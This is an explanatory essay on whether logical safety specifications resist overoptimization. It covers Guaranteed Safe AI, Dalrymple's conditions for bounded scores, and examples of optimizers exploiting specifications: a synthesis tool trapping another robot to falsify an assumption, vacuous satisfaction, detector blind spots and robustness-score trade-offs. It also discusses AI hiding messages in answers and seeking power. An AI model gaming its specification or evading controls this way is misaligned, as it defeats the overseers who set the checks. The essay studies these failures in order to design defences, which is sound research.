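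LapGridWorld also leaves almost no room for a second exploit. The agent has two actions, so banning anticlockwise driving leaves only the behaviour the designers wanted. In a richer task, the reward would keep pushing the agent towards any other exploit the constraint allowed.

### A score with a ceiling

The second part of the argument is about what happens after an agent satisfies the formula. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2020) state in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Games with Linear Temporal Logic Objectives* that a temporal-logic objective can prevent the unintended consequences of hand-shaped rewards. Their training method shows how the ceiling works in practice.

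They first turn the formula into a finite-state machine that tracks the agent's progress. In the simplest case, the agent satisfies the formula if it keeps returning to a set of good states B and visits a set of bad states C only finitely often. Each visit to B pays 1 − γ_B and multiplies all later rewards by γ_B, a number slightly below 1. Ordinary steps pay nothing and multiply later rewards by γ, which is even closer to 1. Visits to C also pay nothing, but shrink later rewards by more than visits to B do. An agent that spends every step in B therefore collects

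(1 − γ_B)(1 + γ_B + γ_B² + …) = 1

and no behaviour can earn more. An agent that visits B only every tenth step earns nearly as much. With γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.9999 its total is 0.92, and with γ_B = 0.999 and γ = 0.999999 it is 0.99. As the factors approach 1, the frequency of visits stops mattering, and Bozkurt and colleagues prove that the expected total approaches the probability of satisfying the formula. An agent on the LapGridWorld track, by contrast, earned more the more often it crossed its dollar tile.

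A ceiling matters because it can keep the error rate from depending on the amount of search. Suppose that a specification accepts 100 of every 1,000 possible plans and that two of those 100 are unsafe. A search that draws plans at random and stops at the first accepted one returns an unsafe plan 2% of the time, whether the computer could have examined a thousand plans or a billion. The specification is still flawed, but a stronger search doesn't make the outcome worse, which is what resisting overoptimization would mean.

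This works only if the agent can reach the ceiling. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* notes that "run as fast as possible" isn't a true-or-false goal, but "win the race" is. If every step carries some chance of entering a losing state, an agent with the goal of winning will still run as fast as it can. The paper uses this example to show that true-or-false goals can express ordinary ambitions, but it also raises a concern about overoptimization, because a true-or-false goal can still push an agent to an extreme.

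Suppose the race is 100 metres long and each second brings a 1% chance of losing. The runner's probability of winning is 82% at 5 metres per second, 90% at 10 and 95% at 20. Running faster always raises the probability, but no speed brings it to 100%. Although the outcome is either true or false, its probability is a matter of degree, and a maximizer will pursue even tiny increases. Bozkurt and colleagues maximize the probability of success against the worst possible behaviour of the environment, with no cap, so their method faces the same pressure whenever success can't be guaranteed.

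### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) builds the ceiling into a general proposal for safe AI. It describes systems with three parts besides the AI. A world model predicts the effects of the AI's outputs, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the outputs meet the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability of failure.

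They exclude any specification that scores the state of the world without an upper limit. A footnote explains that it should be possible to satisfy the specification completely "in order to relieve optimisation pressure". Any specification with an attainable maximum could provide this relief, including a bounded reward function, so it doesn't depend on using logic. Logic's other advantages, in their account, are that outsiders can read and dispute it and that it can express things reward functions typically can't, such as a limit on the probability of an event over time or a question about what would have happened otherwise.

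Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications by how much safety each kind would provide if someone implemented it successfully:

- Level 0: there is no specification.
- Level 1: a pool of human judges evaluates the system.
- Level 2: people write the specification in ordinary language, and a black-box AI interprets it.
- Level 3: people write formal rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalize.
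- Level 4: the specification is a logical formula, but neural networks decide when its predicates are true.
- Level 5: an AI writes a specification in parts, and people audit every part.
- Level 6: people write formal rules for comprehensive safety properties, with substantial effort.
- Level 7: the specification encodes everything that people might want in every context.

The condition "if someone implemented it successfully" matters a great deal, because nobody knows how to write a level 7 specification. The lava robot would be at level 4 if it used a camera and a neural network to recognize lava. G ¬lava would still be a precise rule, but it would forbid only what the network classified as lava. A formula that a program infers from demonstrations and people then check is closer to level 5.

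Dalrymple and colleagues themselves warn that Goodhart's law applies to proxies for vague predicates such as "harm", and conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate if the system is good at planning. They are also doubtful about learning specifications as reward functions, because most kinds of data can't single out the right reward function even in unlimited quantities, and many methods are very sensitive to their assumptions about where the data came from.

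#### Making the errors fall on the safe side

One answer to this warning is to allow errors in only one direction. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss conservative predicates, which are meant to be sufficient for safety but not necessary. Such a predicate rejects many harmless plans, but if it really is sufficient, it accepts no unsafe ones, so an optimizer can't find a loophole however hard it searches.

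*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defence of the approach, gives the example of screening viruses. A laboratory can't hope to predict exactly how ill a virus would make someone, but it could check whether any of the virus's proteins can help it enter a human cell, by modelling each one against each protein on the cell's surface. If none can, the essay argues, the virus can't infect people. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, because they have to enter cells too. But it is conservative only about human infection, so a virus that destroys wheat could pass.

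The essay recommends the same approach to world models. A model that predicts a temperature below 50 degrees can be right without being precise, and that may be enough for a rule against overheating. The model has to include every outcome that might happen, but it can also include many that won't.

If the world model isn't conservative in this way, its errors can add up quickly. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and a policy that provably satisfies its specification for n steps according to the model. In the real world, the policy should then satisfy the specification with a probability of at least

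(1 − ε)ⁿ

For ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Raising it to 98% over the same period requires an ε of about 0.00002, or one error in 50,000 steps. The formula gives a minimum, and the real probability may be much higher because many model errors don't affect safety. But ε must hold in the situations the chosen plan leads to. A planner that compares many plans may choose one that passes only because the model is wrong about it, in which case an error rate measured in ordinary use is too low.

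Proponents of the approach suggest two ways to limit the damage. First, a monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens and hand control to a simpler backup controller when they diverge. Second, the verifier may only need to prove that, for the next few steps, the system will stay in states from which the backup controller could still bring it to safety, rather than prove that the main controller is safe for a thousand steps. "Recoverable" is also easier to define than "safe", although someone must still specify which states count as safe to recover to.

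### Dalrymple's conditions

*A list of core AI safety problems* (Dalrymple, 2023), published a year before the joint paper, sets out in more detail the conditions a specification must meet if a very capable planner is to optimize against it. Dalrymple later started a research programme on these ideas at the British funding agency ARIA. The list doesn't mention the four Goodhart mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish, but each of its conditions addresses at least one of them.

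The score should have a maximum and a minimum, or record only whether a catastrophe occurred. This limit on the score is meant mainly to prevent extremal Goodhart, since an agent gains nothing by pushing a variable to values nobody has seen before. It also weakens regressional Goodhart, because all the plans that pass get the same score and the search does not favour the one whose quality the model overestimates most.

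The score should apply to whole trajectories, including the agent's actions, and not only to the final state of the world. Otherwise, Dalrymple warns, the ends may always justify the means. Scoring trajectories helps against causal Goodhart. A robot that breaks its collision sensor can finish with the same clean record as one that drives carefully, and only the history shows the difference. But if no predicate refers to the sensor's condition, the specification can't distinguish the two histories either.

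The third condition addresses the problem of the race. In an uncertain world, an agent can nearly always raise its probability of success by acquiring more power, so Dalrymple would cap the score at a reasonable probability such as 98%. For example, an agent might have to keep a town's water running, with a 32% chance of failure and the option of adding backup pumps that each halve the risk. Four pumps reduce the chance of failure to 2%, and with the cap, a fifth adds nothing to the score. Without the cap, every additional pump would raise the score. The cap is therefore another defence against extremal Goodhart.

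A cap works only if the agent can reach it. The runner in the earlier example would have to finish the 100 metres in two seconds to have a 98% probability of winning. A runner who can't exceed 10 metres per second can reach only 90%, and so still gains from anything that improves the odds, including tripping a rival. The designer therefore needs to know roughly what an ordinary, safe plan can achieve, and has to set the cap below that.

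Even then, the easiest passing plan to find might involve seizing control of things unrelated to the task. Dalrymple therefore adds a penalty for divergence from the status quo, meaning the course the world would have taken if no powerful AI system had acted. This penalty too guards against extremal Goodhart, because it protects things the specification omits, such as the vase in Krakovna and Kumar's example, by keeping them close to their usual condition.

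However, the penalty is itself a metric that an agent can game. If people were about to do something the model hadn't predicted, the agent could reduce the measured divergence by stopping them. Dalrymple anticipates this form of causal Goodhart and proposes Knightian uncertainty about human decisions as a remedy. The model would contain a wide range of possible probabilities for what people might do, without ranking them, and each plan would be judged by its worst case. Dalrymple argues that the best way to limit the largest possible divergence would then be to leave people alone.

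This is the least developed part of the proposal. A commenter asked how Dalrymple would define divergence, given that any useful action has countless knock-on effects, and how the agent could avoid interfering and still reach its goals. The list doesn't define it, and whether such caution would paralyse an agent is a separate dispute. A more recent version is narrower. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 plan for the ARIA programme, gives the example of an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. This avoids measuring every change in the world, but someone has to define harm.

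The last condition concerns human feedback and is meant to prevent adversarial Goodhart. A sufficiently capable planner that optimizes for human approval will find plans that fool people. Dalrymple would show people the simulated consequences of plans only to help them notice safety properties they forgot to specify. They would then add the missing properties to the formal specification, and approval itself would never be the planner's objective. Some pressure towards fooling people could remain, because if people keep revising the specification until the plans look good, the process still selects for that appearance. But this selection is much weaker than training on approval directly, and every revision produces a written rule that others can inspect.

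Dalrymple also wants a shutdown timer, so that nothing after a fixed date affects the score. An agent with a week to act has less reason to seek power that would take years to become useful, and a shorter period also improves the (1 − ε)ⁿ bound. When a commenter asked about the unfinished mathematics, Dalrymple estimated a chance of about 30% that the whole plan would work in time.

### When a separate reward remains

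All of these conditions apply to the score the agent optimizes. If the specification is only a constraint, as it is for Anwar and colleagues' robots, the optimization pressure still comes from the reward, which may have no upper bound.

In the earlier example, two of every 100 accepted plans were unsafe. Suppose the unsafe plans earn more reward than the safe ones, and the search returns the accepted plan with the highest reward.

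| Accepted plans compared | Chance that the chosen plan is unsafe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 100 | 87% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% |

The specification is the same as before, and writing it in logic wouldn't change any of these numbers. Wachi and colleagues call the same effect "safety hacking".

Defenders can reply that the task needs to be bounded too. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests combining safety and performance into a "reach–avoid" problem, in which the system must reach a goal without entering any forbidden state. In temporal logic this could be written as ¬forbidden U goal, which a plan either satisfies or doesn't. Dalrymple likewise wants to give the most powerful systems only a handful of bounded tasks, such as supplying clean water. The goal for an electricity grid could be to keep costs under a fixed amount per day rather than minimize them.

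This reply is sound, but following it means giving up some performance. The ARIA programme's planned applications include balancing energy grids and managing supply chains, and Ammann estimates the benefits in such fields at hundreds of millions of pounds a year. Much of that money comes from finding cheaper plans than people would find. Operators will be tempted to tighten the cost target each time the system meets it, or to drop the target and minimize cost within the safety constraint. Dropping the target recreates the situation in the table, and repeated tightening gradually leads towards it.

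To stop a system from hiding messages in its answers, the same defence proposes a stricter check, in which the verifier confirms both that a solution is correct and that it is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that solution or decline to answer, so it would convey at most one bit of information. This would also prevent overoptimization among accepted plans, because there would be only one. However, few practical tasks have a single correct answer. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked what fraction of economically valuable work would remain if people used such systems only where they could verify soundness and uniqueness.

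The same commenter asked how anyone could build a conservative model of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. The essay partly concedes the point. It recommends the approach for fields that scientists understand well, such as power grids, and considers it a poor fit for chatbots or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. The case for logical specifications is weakest in these last two areas, because the important predicates are words like "harm" and "deceive", and conservative versions of them would forbid nearly everything.

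ARIA has narrowed its ambitions as well. Its original 2024 plan aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through verified gatekeepers. Ammann now thinks timely international agreement on this is less likely, and the programme has moved £18 million from training AI models to tools for formal modelling and proof, with cybersecurity as the first application. Ammann expects AI to do more and more of the proving. People will then have to place most of their trust in the specifications and the assumptions behind them, and audit both especially carefully.

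## The case that exploitation moves to other parts of the specification

Critics of logical specifications expect a strong optimizer to exploit the parts of a specification outside the formula, even if the formula itself contains no mistake. These parts include assumptions about the environment, predicates that a program has to compute, and often a numerical score that measures how close a learning algorithm is to success. The critics can still grant much of the case for logical specifications. For example, under G ¬lava (never touch lava), no reward makes up for a step onto lava.

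### The nearest unblocked strategy

A general version of the argument appears in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry by Eliezer Yudkowsky on a website that explained ideas in AI alignment. It has three premises:

- The AI chooses plans by their consequences, or runs some other search in which whatever made plan X attractive can make a similar plan X′ attractive too.
- The domain is so rich that nobody can be sure of having described every plan close to X. Tic-tac-toe doesn't qualify, because a designer can go through all the squares and confirm that no other square works like the centre.
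- The AI has no exact definition of what people value in that domain. A chess program does know exactly what counts as a win, so its designers needn't ban bad moves one at a time.

Suppose plan X scores highest and people forbid it. X scored highest because of some result it brings about. The ban leaves the rest of the scoring unchanged, so plans that reach the same result by slightly different means still score nearly as well. If the ban misses one of them, that plan, X′, will likely score highest next. It will probably be about as harmful as X, because it does almost the same thing.

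Arbital illustrates this with an AI that maximizes human happiness and thinks of giving people heroin. The programmers penalize that, so it turns to cocaine. They penalize every listed drug, and it starts designing a new one. After further patches, it plans to build a separate machine to give people heroin, then to pay humans to do it, then to advertise it. The AI behaves well between patches because it isn't yet capable of thinking of the next option. Good behaviour after a patch is therefore weak evidence that the patch covers everything.

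In a naval wargame tournament in the early 1980s, the rules required each fleet to hold back part of its tonnage as fuel tenders. Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, generated the idea of using warships as tenders, so that damaged ships could trade places with fresh ones. The organizers changed the rules for 1982 to slow these swaps. By Lenat's account, the new rules opened more loopholes than they closed. One was to have a damaged ship sink itself so that it wouldn't slow the fleet.

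In a comment on the Arbital entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed with the reasoning but doubted its relevance. He thought nobody sensible would build a system that maximizes something and rules out bad solutions with improvised penalties, because that approach looks doomed anyway. Yudkowsky answered that the problem affects any advanced system that maximizes anything over a rich space. Engineers do build systems that fit this description, such as those that maximize reward within a learned constraint.

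Stuart Armstrong, also an alignment researcher, proposed a way to avoid this. Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, so its programmers forbid it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one, and they forbid that too. Instead of needing a new ban each time, the robot could treat the bans as examples, work out what they have in common and stop breaking vases. Armstrong notes that some learning of this kind is unavoidable, since even the ban on white vases has to apply in every room and under any lighting. The hope is that a varied enough set of bans would lead an AI to infer quite different ones, such as a ban on imprisoning small children.

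This is a good answer for vases, where the intended rule is also the simplest pattern in the examples. A system trained on human writing already has the concept of breaking things and might need only one ban. But programmers ban only the behaviour they notice, so "don't do what the programmers will notice" also fits the examples. Armstrong raises a similar worry, that the AI might learn to manipulate people, and leaves open whether the approach can work. The approach also turns the list of bans into a learned safety specification with its own false acceptances, and the optimizer then searches for plans just outside the learned category. Arbital predicts that examples chosen by people won't cover enough of the possibilities to prevent this, and recommends letting an AI choose only among approved kinds of plan.

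### Making the assumption false

Engineers can seldom build a controller that succeeds whatever happens around it. They usually ask for one that satisfies

assumption → guarantee

where the assumption describes how the environment behaves. A synthesis tool then constructs a controller that makes this formula true against every possible behaviour of the environment. But an implication is also true when its first half is false, so a controller can satisfy the formula by making the assumption fail. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare this to a coach who promises the owners a win provided that none of the players gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning the match or by injuring a player.

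Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, show a synthesis tool doing this in a maze of six cells. Two robots take turns moving by at most one cell and can't enter an occupied cell. Walls separate the upper and lower cells on the left and right, so the robots can only change rows in the middle.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper row | Goal of our robot | Passage | Goal of the other robot |
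| Lower row | Start and goal of the other robot | Passage | Start and goal of our robot |

Each robot is supposed to keep visiting both of its goals forever. In temporal logic, GF means "again and again without end", so the formula is:

(GF other at lower left ∧ GF other at upper right) → (GF ours at upper left ∧ GF ours at lower right)

The designers had an obvious solution in mind. Our robot waits until the other has gone up through the passage and reached the upper right corner. Then it crosses to the upper left, and later the two go back in the same way.

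The tool, slugs, found a different solution. Once the other robot has gone up, our robot drives to the lower left corner and stays there, so the other robot can never return to its goal. This makes the assumption false and therefore the formula true. If the other robot doesn't set off at once, our robot parks in the passage instead and traps it in the lower row. In both cases our robot stops visiting its own goals.

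People wrote this formula by hand, and its predicates are exact because each robot is always in one known cell. The maze therefore shows that a logical specification can be exploited without any learning error. It doesn't show that the problem grows as the search gets stronger, or that methods for learning formulas from data would produce one like this.

The maze weakens the argument that a ceiling on the score protects against bad plans. Satisfying the formula was the highest score slugs could get, and it still produced the bad plan. The search in the earlier example kept to a 2% error rate only because it drew plans at random, whereas slugs follows a fixed procedure. It produced a blocking strategy in every maze Majumdar and colleagues tried where blocking was possible.

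#### Keeping the other robot's options open

Majumdar and colleagues solve the problem with an extra requirement called non-conflictingness. After any finite play that the strategy permits, there must still be some continuation in which the other robot meets its goals. Our robot can therefore never make the other robot's success impossible, though the other robot may still fail through its own choices.

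No temporal-logic formula of the usual kind can express this, because such a formula evaluates one run at a time. Suppose the other robot goes to the upper right corner and stays there forever, while ours goes to the lower left corner and stays there. The slugs strategy can produce this run, but so can a polite strategy in which our robot would have moved out of the way as soon as the other one headed back. A formula that rejects the run therefore rules out both strategies. Telling them apart requires changing the synthesis algorithm so that it considers runs that could have happened but didn't.

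In theory, the new algorithm costs little. When it handles whole sets of states at once, its worst-case running time still grows with the square of the number of states, as it did before. In practice it was roughly ten times slower on the taller mazes:

| Maze (columns × rows) | Ordinary algorithm, blocks the other robot | Non-conflicting algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 states, under 1 s | 46 states, under 1 s |
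| 3 × 10 | 34 states, under 1 s | 1,401 states, 8 s |
| 3 × 20 | 64 states, 21 s | 5,799 states, 201 s |
| 25 × 2 | 94 states, under 1 s | 2,144 states, 4 s |
| 63 × 2 | 397 states, under 1 s | 14,259 states, 32 s |

The blocking strategies are also far smaller. When Majumdar and colleagues let the other robot jump over ours, so that blocking couldn't work, the ordinary algorithm's strategy for the 3 × 20 maze grew from 64 states to 3,926. Blocking is a simpler plan than sharing the passage, so a tool that favors simple controllers would probably produce it too.

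The requirement guarantees that the other robot has some way to reach its goals, but the model may leave out a reason why the robot can't go that way. Majumdar and colleagues give the example of a robot that must return to the lower left to recharge before going to the upper right. Even their improved strategy may block that detour.

#### Earlier remedies

Bloem and colleagues had already surveyed several remedies and found that each fell short somewhere. Part of the trouble is that a plain implication treats three of the four possible outcomes as equally good. A system that cooperates with its environment would rank them differently:

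| | Both broken | Only the assumption broken | Only the guarantee broken | Both kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain implication | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperative ranking | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |

The numbers in the second row are meant only to rank the outcomes. A ranking is enough if the controller can predict each plan's outcome with certainty. If it has to compare a small chance of the worst outcome with a large chance of the second best, the sizes of the numbers matter too, and the designer needs an exchange rate again.

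Another remedy, common for GR(1) formulas, a restricted class for which synthesis is fast, is to read the implication more strictly, so that the system has to keep its step-by-step rules for as long as the environment keeps its own. Suppose a system must grant every request at the next step, and may assume that requests keep coming and that nobody repeats a request before receiving a grant. The system can force the environment to break one of these assumptions by never granting anything. The stricter reading prevents this, because the first missing grant is a violation at a definite step. But if the guarantee only requires that a grant come eventually, no particular step violates it, and never granting anything works again. A small change in the wording therefore brings back the exploit, much as Arbital would predict.

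We can also require that the environment be able to fulfil the assumptions about it whatever the system does. Bloem and colleagues consider this rather strong, and it would reject the maze problem outright. Other methods design strategies for both sides together. One of them, rational synthesis, relies on the other side having no incentive to depart from its proposed strategy. If the other side departs anyway, our robot may have no guarantee.

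An assumption can also fail without the controller causing it. Bloem and colleagues describe a flight control system that must work as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If too many arrive, the controller may stop serving planes altogether and still satisfy the implication, which holds whatever the controller does once the assumption has failed.

### Satisfying a rule without doing anything

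Engineers who check computer chips have long dealt with a related problem called vacuous satisfaction. *LASA* (2025), a paper on using language models to write security rules for chips, illustrates it with the rule that every request must eventually lead to a grant. A system that never receives a request satisfies this rule, but we learn nothing about how it handles requests. The learned rule that cooling may run only in an occupied room has the same weakness, because a system that never runs the cooling satisfies it.

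The problem is common. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) cites a 2001 report by Beer and colleagues that about 20% of specifications typically pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. According to that report, these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment.

Software can check for vacuity. The simplest method replaces one part of the formula with "true" and checks the system, then replaces the same part with "false" and checks again. If the result is the same both times, that part made no difference. According to *LASA*, the total computation grows only in proportion to the length of the formula, on top of the computation for an ordinary check. This test would catch the slugs strategy, because the other robot never keeps visiting both of its goals, so the formula stays true even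 if "false" replaces the requirement on our robot.

A slightly subtler strategy would pass the vacuity check. Suppose our robot shares the passage properly if the other robot sets off immediately, but traps it forever if it hesitates. Both robots reach their goals in some runs, so the requirement on our robot makes a difference and the formula isn't vacuous. Non-conflictingness would still rule this strategy out, because it applies after every stretch of play.

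The checker also has to account for how the predicates relate to each other. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) gives an example formula, which roughly requires that within ten seconds either the speed exceeds 100 or a further period of up to ten seconds begins in which it exceeds 80. The first condition is redundant because any speed over 100 is also over 80, but a checker that treats the two conditions as unrelated symbols will miss this.

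Some methods try to prevent empty solutions while building the controller. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019) points out that synthesis tools fill in whatever the specification leaves open, so different tools produce different controllers from the same formula. It recommends controllers that satisfy the formula but no stronger version of it. *LTL Reactive Synthesis with a Few Hints* (2023) lets users add examples of the behaviour they want. Both approaches help with gaps that somebody can anticipate. The examples also raise the same question as Armstrong's reply, of how far a system will generalize from a few cases.

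### Predicates and the detectors behind them

Suppose a delivery robot has to stop whenever a person is in front of it. The rule is G (person → stop), but the robot has no direct access to the fact that a person is there. It has a camera and a neural network that reports "person" or "no person". What a verifier can prove is

G (detected → stop)

To get from this to the rule people wanted, it also needs

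G (person → detected)

Together the two statements imply the original rule. The first is a matter of logic and programming. The second is an empirical claim about a neural network, and it is false whenever the network misses somebody. When that happens, "detected" is false and the formula does not constrain the robot, just as when an assumption is broken.

Whether an optimizer exploits such mistakes depends on what else it is rewarded for. If the robot gets more reward for faster deliveries, stopping reduces its reward. A route that passes people is faster if the detector misses them, so a planner that compares many routes tends to pick routes where the detector fails. The planner doesn't need any concept of a detector error to do this, since it might learn only that deliveries go faster through a badly lit alley. If it controls the robot's camera or headlights, it can also make the detector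 miss people more often.

A short formula can contain very complex predicates. Arbital makes this point about "poisonous", which people use as a single word even though the boundary between poisonous and harmless molecules is enormously complicated. A rule such as "never serve anything poisonous" depends on that entire boundary. Since a learned classifier draws the boundary, the nearest unblocked strategy becomes the nearest poison that the classifier lets through.

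Conservative predicates, which Dalrymple and colleagues recommend, are a partial answer. For example, the detector could report a person unless it is certain that the way is clear. But the dangerous mistake depends on where the predicate appears in the formula. For G (person → stop), it is missing a person. If the robot must also eventually find a trapped person, a false report is dangerous because it lets the robot stop searching. One detector can't be biased in both directions, so the formula needs two predicates with different thresholds. The designer has to notice every predicate that plays both roles.

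The kind of error the designer plans for also matters. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) trains controllers to allow for sensor noise. In one example, the target region runs from 3 to 5, and a reading of 3.1 counts as inside with a probability of 60%, rising to 100% further inside the region. This encourages the controller to stay well inside the region, which is a sensible precaution against random noise. It doesn't help against a detector that confidently and consistently misses people in dark clothing, because those errors aren't random and an optimizer can exploit them on every run.

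### When satisfaction becomes a score

Specifications that can only be satisfied or violated are hard to use with learning algorithms. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, call standard temporal logic too unforgiving for learning. Suppose that at each step, one action keeps the robot safe with certainty and another with probability 99.99%. The second is certain to fail eventually, so it is worthless under an "always" rule. But no fixed number of trials is enough to tell such cases apart in general.

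Littman and colleagues therefore let each temporal operator expire with some small probability at every step. This makes the rule learnable but reduces the penalty for late violations. If "always" has a 10% chance of expiring at each step, a robot that avoids lava for 50 steps and then drives into it loses only about 0.5% of its score, because the chance that the rule is still in force is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. A lower chance of expiry keeps the rule in force for longer but makes learning harder.

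#### Robustness

A more common method uses signal temporal logic, or STL, whose predicates are inequalities over measured quantities. A rule might say that the distance to the nearest person must be at least one metre. STL comes with a number called robustness, which measures how far a run is from breaking the rule, or how badly it breaks it. Jones, Aksaray and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning*, define it piece by piece. With ρ for robustness:

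- For an inequality f(s) ≥ c, ρ is f(s) − c.
- For "φ and ψ", ρ is the smaller of the two values.
- For "φ or ψ", ρ is the larger of the two values.
- For "always φ", ρ is the smallest value of φ at any time.
- For "eventually φ", ρ is the largest value of φ at any time.

A run satisfies the formula if its score is positive and violates it if the score is negative. In a navigation example from Jones and colleagues, a path through the centre of the required regions scores 0.3, while a path that barely enters one of the regions scores 0.05.

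Several researchers have proposed robustness as a cure for reward hacking, which is the exploitation of a badly designed reward. *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (2016) does so, as do Kapoor, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*. But maximizing average robustness brings back the trade-off that logic was supposed to remove. Suppose a robot has to stay at least one metre away from people. A careful policy always passes at 1.1 metres and scores 0.1. Another policy passes at 3 metres in nine runs out of ten and at half a metre in the tenth. It scores

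0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.75

The second policy breaks the rule in a tenth of its runs and scores more than seventeen times as much.

*Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own method. It proves that if a satisfying run is available from nearly every starting point, the policy with the highest return satisfies the specification almost surely. But when the environment includes chance events, the guarantee weakens to a loose bound, and a policy that usually succeeds by a wide margin can earn a higher return than one that always succeeds narrowly. Bozkurt and colleagues do not optimize average robustness for a similar reason.

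Jones and colleagues defend maximizing expected robustness. They prove that for some systems the policy with the highest expected robustness is also the one most likely to satisfy the formula. In their two robot simulations, maximizing robustness did better on both measures when training was short. It is also useful when no policy can satisfy the formula, because it returns the one that comes closest. Maximizing the probability of success may return any policy in that case, since the probability is zero for all of them.

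By contrast, Bozkurt and colleagues found in 2026 experiments on five simulated control tasks that controllers trained on robustness usually satisfied the formula less often than those trained on rewards built from the formula's structure, especially when the rule included a deadline. But the two groups also had different kinds of memory, so the robustness score may not explain the difference. In a cleaner comparison, the researchers removed the credit for margins from their own method. Success rates changed little, although the margins got smaller. These results suggest that a learner can often succeed without credit for margins, but they don't show that optimizers exploit that credit.

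#### A high score for never touching the object

*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) reports an unintended result from using robustness to score the runs of six robot policies. The rule was that the robot's hand must not drop below a certain height during contact. Runs with contact scored around 0, while runs without it scored around 80. One policy failed to make contact in most of its runs, and so received the highest scores.

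The definition of robustness explains this. "If contact, then high enough" means the same as "no contact, or high enough", and "or" takes the larger value. A run without contact therefore gets credit for how far it was from contact, presumably measured on a different scale from the height of the hand. The specification is again satisfied vacuously, but this time with a high score. The researchers used the score to evaluate finished policies, so no optimizer had exploited it. A robot trained to maximize it would have a strong incentive to avoid all contact.

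Even without vacuity, a mismatch of scales can make part of a rule irrelevant. In one task from Kapoor and colleagues, a cart has to stay within 0.1 of the centre of its track while keeping a pole within 12 degrees of vertical. Because "and" takes the smaller value, the score can't exceed 0.1. If the program measures angles in radians, 12 degrees is about 0.21, so a perfectly centred cart gets the maximum score whether the pole is upright or leaning by 6 degrees. If it uses degrees, the pole can lean by almost 12 degrees without lowering the score. This did no harm in the experiment, where the pole stayed up for all 200 steps. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) calls this effect masking, because the most critical part of the signal hides everything else. *Optimization with Temporal and Logical Specifications via Generalized Mean-based Smooth Robustness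 Measures* (Uzun, Elango and colleagues, 2024) offers a measure that addresses masking and still has the right sign for every run. That doesn't settle how an average over runs should weigh violations against margins.

Designers can limit that trade-off by capping the reward for satisfying runs. Suppose a satisfying run earns between 0 and m, and a violating run always loses at least v. A policy that breaks the rule with probability q then averages at most (1 − q)m − qv. If q exceeds m/(m + v), this average is negative, so the policy can't beat one that always obeys. With m = 0.01 and v = 1, the threshold is about 1%. Lowering m strengthens the guarantee but removes most of the information about margins that made robustness attractive.

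### Whether people can read and repair the gaps

Defenders of logic can accept all these examples and still prefer formulas. People can read a formula, find the gap and fix it, whereas nobody can look through the weights of a neural reward model and list the answers it overrates. The maze example supports this view, because Majumdar and colleagues could explain exactly why the robot parked in the corner, and their remedy rules out every strategy that blocks the other robot within the model, rather than just banning particular corners. The second premise of the nearest unblocked strategy argument fails here, because an algorithm can examine a small maze as completely as a person can examine tic-tac-toe. The premise holds again if the model omits something, such as a battery that needs charging.

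Repairing a specification can also remove a safety rule. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) discusses a controller that gives two devices access to a shared connection on a chip. One of its rules forbids granting access while the connection is locked. The original specification assumed that the connection would never be locked, which turned out to be false. An earlier automatic method repaired the specification by dropping both the assumption and the locking rule. The repaired specification was consistent, but it no longer prohibited access while the connection was locked.

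Georgescu and colleagues show that better repairs exist. One assumes only that the connection always eventually becomes unlocked again, written GF unlocked. Another assumes that it is never locked while a device has access, written G (access → unlocked). With either assumption, the specification can keep all its original rules. But the second is less safe if the specification is a plain implication, because the controller can break the assumption itself by granting access during a lock, and then it satisfies the formula whatever it does. It can't break the first assumption, because somebody else controls the lock. Both formulas are short and easy to read, but readers will notice this difference only if they ask what the controller could do to make each assumption false.

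Their own method searches for many possible repairs and ranks them. In all five of their case studies, it found repairs that kept every guarantee. This is good evidence that people and software can improve a formula after a failure, though somebody has to observe the failure first. Waiting for a failure may be acceptable when testing a chip, but it is much less acceptable if the first failure is a catastrophe.

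Reading a specification helps least when its predicates are learned. An engineer can see that G (detected → stop) depends on the detector, but can't read the detector any more easily than a reward model. The formula does give the engineer a narrower question to test. They can photograph people at night, in the rain or behind parked cars and count how often the detector misses them. It's less obvious where to start testing a reward model that combines safety, speed and politeness in one number.

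## The case for limiting the search and acting cautiously under doubt

Nearly every learned safety specification, whether a formula or a neural network, accepts some unsafe behavior. Some researchers therefore focus less on the specification's form and more on how a system uses it. They limit how hard the optimizer searches, or they track where the specification might be wrong and make the system cautious there.

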